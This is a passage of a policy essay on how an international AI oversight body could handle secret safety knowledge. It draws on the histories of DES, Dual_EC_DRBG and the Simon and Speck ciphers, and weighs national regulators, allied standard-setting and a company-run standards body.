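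IBM's team knew about the attack by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. For example, for any input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs could produce the same output difference. Outside researchers published the attack only around 1990. Even then, the best version required the target machine to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of text chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

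IBM and NSA had kept quiet because the attack worked against many other codes, and explaining the defence would have revealed the attack to other countries. This closely resembles the situation Trager and colleagues have in mind. DES protected its users against an attack they had never heard of, and the attack stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years. Researchers at Stanford had worked out several of the design criteria from the published tables as early as 1976, but nobody outside IBM and NSA seems to have used them to work out the attack.

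The secrecy may also have left DES weaker than it could have been. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, a related attack that needed less text. Coppersmith writes that a stricter version of one design criterion would have made DES more resistant to this attack, but that as far as he remembers, the team didn't use one. If IBM had published its criteria in 1977, an outsider might have suggested the stricter version.

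### The 56-bit key

The critics also complained that the key was too short. They could see this without secret knowledge, because an attacker can always try every key, and each bit removed from the key halves the number of keys to try.

According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency helped IBM strengthen the S-boxes in DES but also tried to persuade it to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Some NSA staff worried that a good public standard would spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists whose messages the agency wanted to read. They wondered whether DES could resist every attack except a massive search through the keys, yet be weak enough for an attacker with very expensive equipment to break that way.

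In 1998 a digital rights group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for about $130,000 that found a DES key in 4.5 days on average. At the same speed, the other two key lengths would have given these times:

| Key length | Possible keys | Average search time |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits, NSA's preference | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 25 minutes |
| 56 bits, the standard | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 4.5 days |
| 64 bits, the earlier length | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 years |

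Outsiders had predicted this. Most participants at a workshop in August 1976 thought a machine costing $10 million to $12 million could search all the keys in six months to ten years. One scientist expected that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The NBS answered that its own computers would take 17,000 years, which didn't address what an attacker might build.

NSA gave sound advice on the S-boxes, even though outsiders couldn't explain them, but its advice on the key length was bad, as outsiders were able to assess. It has also not been fully open about the key length. In 2011 George told a conference that NSA had changed the S-boxes and hadn't seen "any need to change anything else", which is hard to reconcile with the agency's own history.

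DES nevertheless became the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world, according to NIST. This seems to be evidence against the expectation that unexplained advice is less persuasive. But the NBS needed no votes from other countries, and the American government could tell its own offices to use the standard. NIST later changed its approach. To replace DES, it invited designs from anyone, received 21, and picked five for further public analysis before choosing a winner. NIST says this openness "virtually precludes suspicion of secret trap doors".

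### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption needs unpredictable numbers, especially for making keys. Computers usually get them from a generator, a program that turns a secret starting value into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can predict the rest of the stream and any keys made from it.

Dual_EC_DRBG, one of four generators that NIST approved in guidance from 2006, relied on two constants printed in the standard. In his 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, NIST's John Kelsey explains that the constants came from the generator's designers at NSA. If the designers picked them at random, the generator was secure. But a designer who chose both constants together could build in a secret relationship between them, use it to work out the generator's internal state from a small amount of output, and then predict all later output.

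Nobody else could find that relationship by studying the constants, and the output would look just as random as before. A customer who buys a safe is in a similar position if the manufacturer may have kept the combination. The customer can test the door and lock thoroughly and still not know whether somebody else can open the safe.

The drafters knew about the problem. It came up at a meeting of X9, the banking standards committee where the work had started, but according to Kelsey it "didn't seem like a real threat". The obvious solution was to generate new constants in a way that anyone could verify was random. But at least one company had already built a product with the original constants, so the drafters kept them and allowed users to generate their own, which nobody did as far as NIST knows.

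In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible trapdoor in a short talk at a cryptography conference. They didn't claim that NSA had used it. NIST kept the generator in its guidance for another six years.

In September 2013, newspaper reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, strongly suggested that the agency had inserted a trapdoor in the generator. The Benton Institute's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* quotes a leaked claim that NSA "became the sole editor" of the NIST publication. NIST told everyone to stop using the generator and reopened the guidance for comment. It dropped the generator from a new draft the following April, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014). NIST's reasons, quoted in SecurityWeek (2014), were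 its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm".

Because of the standard, the constants had meanwhile ended up in commercial products. The security company RSA made Dual_EC_DRBG the default generator in some of its software, and its chief, Art Coviello, later said this had allowed the company to meet government requirements. The episode also damaged NIST, which had to review its whole process for developing cryptographic standards.

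Outsiders still can't prove that the NSA kept the secret relationship. If it didn't, the agency would find that very hard to prove, because it is difficult to show that you don't know something. Verifiably random constants would have protected the agency's reputation as well as the users.

Kelsey's slides end with a question about "transitive trust". Companies trusted NIST, which trusted NSA. An IAIO that passed on a state's unexplained rule would be in NIST's position, and its members might blame it for a bad rule even if it had acted in good faith.

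### Simon and Speck

NSA published two of its own ciphers, Simon and Speck, in June 2013, three months before the reports about Dual_EC_DRBG. The ciphers were meant for small, cheap devices such as sensors and electronic tags. The agency described both completely, but at first said little about why it had chosen those designs or how it had tested them.

The United States then asked the ISO/IEC committee for security techniques to adopt them. Delegates from several countries, including American allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, objected. They complained that the explanation was thin and doubted that the world needed more ciphers of this kind. They also remembered Dual_EC_DRBG. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, said openly that he didn't trust the designers.

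NSA replied that outside cryptographers had published more than 70 papers analysing the ciphers, and that it knew of no way to break them. In 2017 it released notes on the design and withdrew the weaker versions from the proposal. In 2018 the stronger versions still failed to win the large majority ISO requires, and the committee dropped them.

Both designs are very simple, which leaves little room to hide a trapdoor, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full ciphers. The delegates may therefore have rejected two good standards. But they could reasonably fear that NSA knew about an attack nobody else had discovered. The history of DES had cleared the agency of suspicion over the S-boxes, but it also showed that NSA could know about such an attack for more than a decade.

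Later in 2018, ISO published Simon and Speck anyway, in two standards for electronic tags (ISO/IEC 29167-21 and 29167-22) from a different committee. A state could likewise take an unexplained AI rule to the committee least equipped to question it.

On the whole, the dispute supports Trager and colleagues' expectation. It also suggests that a designer's reputation can matter more than how much the designer explains. NSA eventually revealed far more about Simon and Speck than anyone had about DES in the 1970s, but it persuaded fewer people.

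### When to accept an unexplained rule

A standards body can reasonably accept a rule without reasons if other people can test it, following it can't secretly benefit its author, and the author has a record of candour. Few rules will fully meet all three conditions.

A test is only useful if it can find the fault that people are worried about. Anyone could count the possible DES keys, and years of public attacks on the S-boxes gave good reason to trust them, but no amount of testing could have shown that the Dual_EC_DRBG constants were safe. AI rules add a difficulty that cryptographers mostly don't face, because a needlessly strong cipher usually does little harm, while an AI rule can also be too strict. Members will therefore want evidence that the danger justifies the restrictions. They may not be able to get any if the danger comes from a method they have never seen.

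Self-interest does less damage when it is open. NSA stood to gain from a short key, but critics could see the key's length and argue about it. With Dual_EC_DRBG, they couldn't see whether NSA gained anything. A standards body can reduce the opportunity for hidden gain by setting the details itself. The state might say only that the current threshold is too high and leave the IAIO to choose the new number by a published procedure.

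A state's record of candour is most useful when the rule it recommends is hard to test, but such a record usually takes a long time to build. IBM waited 17 years after the adoption of DES to explain the S-boxes. AI secrets tend to expire sooner, which could let states build a record faster. When it recommends a rule, a state could write down its reasons and publish a hash of the document, a short code that would reveal any later change. Once the secret method became public, the state would release the document so that everyone could check that it hadn't invented the reasons afterwards. After a few revisions, the other members would know whose advice to trust. A state could still claim that its reasons had to remain secret for decades, so the IAIO might let a rule lapse unless the state explained it by an agreed date.

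### Two invented AI rules

Suppose an American company finds a way to train dangerous models with a tenth of the usual computation. In response, the United States advises the IAIO to lower its compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP, but won't say why.

Other members can partly test the advice by evaluating existing models between the two thresholds. If those models are harmless, members will know that the new rule hasn't caught anything dangerous yet, though a secret method may still exist. The rule also burdens other countries' companies. A Chinese developer that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and older methods would face extra checks, even though the model was no more dangerous than before. But everyone can see that burden, American companies bear it too, and the IAIO can raise the threshold if the danger never appears.

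If regulators suddenly cut a threshold without publishing their reasons, readers could not be sure why. They might suspect a gain in efficiency, but regulators might instead have found existing models more dangerous than expected, or simply have wanted to cover more companies.

Suppose the United States instead recommends another rule, also hypothetical: "No developer may let a model write the tasks on which it trains." Again it gives no reasons, but withholding them conceals little, because rivals can tell from the rule itself what to try.

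Publishing the ban could help a rival considerably. A company might have 50 ideas for improving its training, one of which is the forbidden practice. If each takes two weeks to try and the company tries them in random order, it will need about 51 weeks on average to find the right one. After reading the ban, it can start with that one and finish in two weeks. From the lower threshold, the company could at most have learned that the search might be worthwhile.

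A ban on a training practice has to describe the practice, so withholding the explanation protects only the finer details, such as the settings that make the practice work. The Data Encryption Standard avoided this problem because its published tables contained the defence without naming the attack.

The ban also does badly on the other conditions. To test whether the practice was dangerous, members would have to train models with and without it, which would teach them how to use it. A dishonest government could propose banning a harmless practice that its rivals depended on. Or its own companies might secretly keep using the banned practice, which would be much harder for inspectors to spot than a large data centre. Other members would have little evidence to judge by except the state's record.

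Some bans reveal much less, because naming a practice hardly helps anyone if it is already well known or only saves developers effort without improving their models. OpenAI has published its advice on what information automated graders should receive, so a rule on that subject would reveal nothing new.

The IAIO could therefore reasonably adopt the lower threshold for a limited time, since the rule mostly leads to extra evaluations and is easy to reverse. It should probably refuse the unexplained ban on the secret practice. A state that wanted to stop the practice without naming it could look for a safety test that models trained that way would fail, and propose that instead of a ban. It might not find one, and even if it did, a skilled reader might infer the practice from the test, as the Stanford researchers inferred some of IBM's criteria from the S-boxes.

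## Leaving the secrets with national regulators or allied states

If proposing an international ban would reveal the dangerous practice, a government could instead ban the practice at home. It would write the ban into its companies' licences, keep the licences confidential and tell the IAIO nothing about the practice. This approach would suit the IAIO, because it would certify countries and leave national regulators to oversee companies. Trager and colleagues describe those regulators as a "firewall" that limits how much sensitive information reaches international officials.

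### What an international auditor would see

Suppose an American company applies for a licence to train a large model. It tells the American regulator what training methods, data and chips it plans to use. The regulator's engineers ask for a change and then grant the licence. When an IAIO auditor visits, she reads the licensing law, checks that the regulator has enough qualified staff and the legal power to stop a training run, and counts how many applications it has delayed or refused. She can do this without learning how the company trains its models.

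The IAIO could leave some rules on training to national regulators and require each regulator to keep its rules in line with the best methods its country's companies use. That would put the frontier knowledge in the national rules. But those rules would differ from country to country, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a country had a looser rule because its companies used safer methods or because its regulator was lax.

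Secrets can also leak from a national regulator. Trager and colleagues warn that intruders could copy data from domestic systems as well as from the IAIO's. Since most of the leading developers are American, a spy inside the American regulator might find much of what the IAIO would otherwise have held. A national agency is still easier to protect in some ways. It can restrict hiring to citizens vetted by its own security services, its government can prosecute anyone who leaks, and no foreign delegation has a right to see the drafts.

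### Two kinds of aviation audit

Civil aviation already divides the work like this, with ICAO auditing the national authorities that oversee airlines. It also helps countries that do badly. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, its staff ran training there with experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States, while France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Governments can share this knowledge freely because teaching someone to inspect an airline doesn't make them dangerous. An IAIO could teach a new regulator how to run a licensing office, but it would have to be more careful about teaching it to recognise the most powerful AI training methods.

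Trager and colleagues point out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Aircraft also became much better in those 75 years, so the audits can't be the only cause of the decline. Plane crashes are also hard to miss, while a company can use a dangerous model internally for months without outsiders noticing. A weak AI regulator might therefore keep its good reputation for longer than a weak aviation regulator would.

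The United States relies partly on ICAO, but its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also runs its own programme, the International Aviation Safety Assessment, which judges whether other countries' aviation authorities are competent. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country with leading AI companies could set up a similar programme. If it knew of a danger that it wouldn't explain to the IAIO or to other governments, it could still use that knowledge to decide which foreign regulators to trust.

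The parallel is imperfect. The FAA assesses whether a country can meet international standards, which the country can read and use to correct its mistakes. A country that failed an American AI assessment for a secret reason wouldn't know what to correct, and might conclude that Washington was protecting American companies from competition. China could also start its own assessment and fail the United States.

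Trager and colleagues also consider a stronger version, in which countries would have to let the IAIO or a leading state monitor their companies directly before they could buy advanced chips or sell AI products. They expect this to be controversial and worry that an IAIO certificate would lose its appeal if countries needed a second approval.

### A secret tenfold gain

The best case for leaving secrets with national regulators is Trager and colleagues' example of a tenfold efficiency gain that only one company knows about. That company's regulator may be able to handle the matter until the method spreads.

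Suppose that with ordinary methods, developers need 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model with some dangerous capability, and the IAIO has set its compute threshold there. An American company then finds a way to do it with 10²⁴ FLOP. It tells the American regulator, which orders the company to treat every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP as if it exceeded the international threshold. Other companies' models trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP are still well short of the danger level, because nobody else has the method. If the IAIO lowered its threshold at once, it would burden foreign companies for no immediate benefit and hint that somebody had made a discovery.

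This works only if the company tells its regulator and the regulator acts. The model also has to stay under control. If the company sells access to it abroad, or a thief copies the weights, foreign regulators will face a dangerous model whose training computation looks too small to worry about. They need to know that the model is dangerous, but not how it was trained with so little computation. The American regulator could give them its test results and keep the method secret.

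Once foreign developers learn the method, the international threshold is too high by a factor of ten. If the method reaches them d months after the discovery, and the IAIO starts its revision in month s and takes r months, the threshold will be out of date for

s + r − d

months, or not at all if the result is zero or less. The following table uses a d of 9 and an r of 12:

| When the IAIO starts its revision | When the new threshold takes effect | Time with an outdated threshold |
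|---|---|---|
| Month 9, when the method reaches foreign developers | Month 21 | 12 months |
| Month 4, after a confidential warning | Month 16 | 7 months |
| Month 0, on the day of the discovery | Month 12 | 3 months |

Even immediate disclosure leaves a gap of three months. If the body took about two years, ICAO's average for a new standard, the gap would be 15 months. A body that could change the number in three months would have no gap if it started in month 6, so the home government could wait until then to disclose. A slow international body has to start changing its rules long before the method spreads, so it can't fully rely on national regulators to make up for its delays.

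The IAIO could shorten the last step by agreeing on the lower threshold in advance. Its members might approve 10²⁴ FLOP as a reserve threshold that takes effect as soon as, say, three national regulators report that their companies can reach the danger level with that much compute. Or the IAIO could use the lower threshold from the start as a safety margin, which would require no warning but would subject many harmless models to extra checks.

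A harder problem is that the home government may not know when the method has spread. It could watch for staff who leave for foreign companies, published papers that come close to the idea, and foreign models that perform unusually well for their reported computation, but the last sign appears only after somebody has trained the model. A Chinese company might also discover the method independently and tell only the Chinese regulator. Each government would then think that only its own company had the method, although two separate discoveries within a year suggest that a third company may soon find it too.

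### When a government protects its own companies

The firewall also hides evidence about the regulator from the IAIO. A government may go easy on its companies because it wants them to beat foreign rivals, and the IAIO would have to notice this without seeing the material behind the regulator's decisions. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who compared his inspectors to a company that checks lifts. He said that if a sign stated that the owner of the house had inspected the lift, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility".

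An auditor can fairly easily tell whether a regulator has the right laws and enough staff, and countries tend to fix such failings when somebody checks. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, found 76% of countries in compliance with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But Trager and colleagues note that trends in money laundering are difficult to measure, so it is hard to know how much the better rules reduced it.

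The auditor has to examine individual cases to find out whether a regulator enforces its rules. Suppose a regulator has approved 20 training runs and deliberately overlooked serious dangers in four of them. If the auditor examines five files at random, she has about a 72% chance of picking at least one of the four. But she also has to recognise the danger, and the file she needs for that may also describe the company's secret method. More thorough checks for favouritism therefore expose more of these secrets to the IAIO.

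An international inspector could read the files in the regulator's offices without taking copies, or test the finished models herself. Testing would catch a regulator that had approved an obviously dangerous model. It would work less well if the danger arose during training, or if the company never released the model.

The American government's testing centre is a real national body that differs greatly from the regulator this scheme needs. Until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that five leading American developers were giving the centre early access to their models, and that it had completed more than 40 assessments. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin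 to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, companies often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, the agreements allow tests in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

The centre's staff therefore know things about unreleased models that most foreign governments don't, but this is mostly knowledge of what finished models can do. In the tenfold example, the regulator would also have to know how much computation the company's best method saves, and have the power to impose a stricter threshold. Companies deal with the centre voluntarily, and Tom's Hardware noted that the centre had no permanent legal standing. An IAIO auditor probably wouldn't need to read any confidential files before refusing to certify this arrangement.

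By November the centre's independence was also in doubt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a body with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

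This doesn't prove that the American government is hiding dangers, since a testing body might reasonably stop publishing reports that would help attackers. But Congress has asked the centre to explain its silence, and foreign governments have even less information. They can't tell whether the centre is silent to protect secrets or to protect companies, much as outsiders couldn't tell why South Korea withheld its shipbuilders' costs.

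A government may also treat its own companies unequally. In April the centre's new director, Collin Burns, lost his job after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to his former employer, Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. A regulator that answers to politicians might be too strict with one company and too lenient with its rival, so the auditor would have to look for undue strictness as well as leniency.

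Even a clear finding of favouritism might be hard to act on. Other members could fairly easily do without the AI products of a small country that lost its certificate, but if the United States lost its certificate, they would have to give up AI services that many of their own companies and public offices use. Other governments are therefore least likely to punish the countries with the most secrets behind the firewall.

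### Standards written by allies

Another option is to share the secrets only among allied states. Trager and colleagues describe a "club" of aligned countries that writes its own standards. Its members would be more willing to tell each other what they know, and to take each other's word about what they keep secret. A smaller group could also start sooner. But countries outside the club would have less reason to see the standards as legitimate or to follow them.

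Kristina Fort's 2024 paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three possible memberships in more detail. It considers how national AI institutes could help write standards, and rates each group on responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. Responsiveness is the ability to keep up with AI. Legitimacy depends on broad participation and the support of the countries that matter. Expertise means enough technical knowledge to write standards that people can use and check.

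| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration: the EU and ten countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
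| The ISO/IEC committee for AI standards, SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The ratings are Fort's own judgements, and some are debatable. For example, her table gives the Seoul group low legitimacy, but she says elsewhere that its exclusivity might reduce legitimacy "slightly". Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, is also a strange choice for the slowest group. Fort reports that NIST considers the subject important but thinks it needs more basic research before anyone standardises it.

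Fort's examples fit the need for secrecy fairly well, though she doesn't rate the groups on how well they would keep secrets. In her examples, the allies set safety thresholds, which may require frontier knowledge, and a group that includes both the United States and China handles incident response. Members of that group can agree on whom to call and how to shut a system down without discussing how anyone trains models. She suggests the allies could later submit their standards to ISO and IEC. By the time the larger committee saw a threshold, the methods behind it might already be public.

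The allies could probably write standards faster than ISO and IEC, and they could build on the existing international network of AI institutes. Fort points out that most institutes would need a broader mandate and more staff first. She hopes other countries would copy their standards because the institutes have a good reputation, as many have copied European rules.

But allies don't always share, as the White House's reported request to withhold new models from British testers suggests. If the United States hesitates to show Britain a finished model, it may be even less willing to explain a training method to all the other Seoul signatories. Allies also sometimes doubt each other's word, as the NSA found with its Simon and Speck ciphers.

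The larger weakness of an allied standard is that Chinese developers wouldn't have to follow it. Many of them release their models' weights, so people in allied countries could download models that don't meet the standard. Allied governments could ban businesses from using these models, but they would struggle to stop individuals from running them. The allies can therefore keep American methods from China more easily than they can protect themselves from a dangerous Chinese model.

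Inviting China would extend the rules to its companies but also bring in the government that could gain most from American methods. Fort expects American suspicion of China to be the main obstacle, and thinks China might not want to join a forum full of American allies. She suggests that the American and Chinese institutes could work together without the others. Fewer people would then be able to leak secrets, but most of the countries affected by the results would be left out.

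### A standards body run by the companies

The companies could also write the standards themselves, without governments. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the three companies hoped to launch a body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

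Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to reports summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

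Such a body could take its experts straight from the companies, so nobody would have to teach frontier methods to officials from dozens of countries. Three companies could also agree on a new test in a few weeks if they wanted to, whereas ISO and IEC need 20 weeks for their ballots alone.

But the secrets would not be entirely safe, because the members compete with each other. OpenAI has as much reason to hide a tenfold gain from Google as from a foreign government. If the three companies wrote a rule together, each might share only what it expected the others to know already. The body could employ independent staff whom each company briefed privately, but it would then hold several companies' methods in one place, with all the dangers of an IAIO and perhaps less protection from national security services.

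The companies would also be writing their own rules. They could choose tests that their models already pass, or requirements that a smaller competitor can't afford. Stan notes that Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI. The companies based their plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on behalf of the industry. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA and can overrule it. Without government backing, the new authority might have no stronger penalty than expelling a member, and the reports don't settle what enforcement powers it would have.

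Foreign governments would have little reason to treat the body's approval as proof that a model was safe. Chinese companies, and American ones outside the founding group, would have had no part in writing its standards. The body could still supply an IAIO with well-tested drafts, but an independent reviewer would have to check them and would need some of the knowledge the companies had kept to themselves.

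### Governments' efforts in autumn 2026

On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. They are a minority of the world's countries, even counting each EU member separately. On 23 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that the world needed national and international standards. The countries' call doesn't give any of them access to a company's secrets. Whoever holds those secrets now keeps them until governments agree on a body that could receive them.

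The Paris call of 9 November, issued at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron, goes into more detail. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by shared technical standards that would "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities". The full text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the signatories to publishing the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format. It therefore recognises that standards need to stay current and that some knowledge needs to be held back, but it doesn't say who decides which findings are sensitive.

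The signatories want a public repository, which could include benchmarking tools and red-teaming protocols. These would help countries with little expertise, but some might also show people how to get dangerous behaviour out of a model they have downloaded. The signatories would need to check each protocol before publishing it, and probably again when more capable open-weight models appeared.

Under the Paris text, national authorities would set or recognise the safety standards and oversee compliance, and independent evaluators would assess the companies. Sensitive knowledge would therefore stay mostly with the companies, their evaluators and national authorities, much as Trager and colleagues want. But the text does not provide for audits like the IAIO's, in which international officials would check the national authorities. If a government shielded its companies, the other signatories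 would have no agreed way to find out.

Government.nl lists nine countries that signed the Paris Call: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to follow standards overseen by national authorities, but their own government had made no such promise in Paris. Stanciuc also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call is too weak. The signatories didn't agree on any shared limits to risk.

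The United States and China have their own talks. Fort, writing in 2024, mentions official talks in Geneva and unofficial dialogues between experts. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. Other countries take no part in these bilateral talks, even though a serious incident could easily affect them.

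An incident channel is one of the easier things for rivals to share. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computer networks, Chinese engineers would need to know quickly what the agents were doing, which systems they had reached and how to shut them out. The Americans could probably share this without explaining how the company had trained the model. But if the cause lay in the training and the two governments wanted a common rule to prevent another incident, the Americans would have to reveal more.
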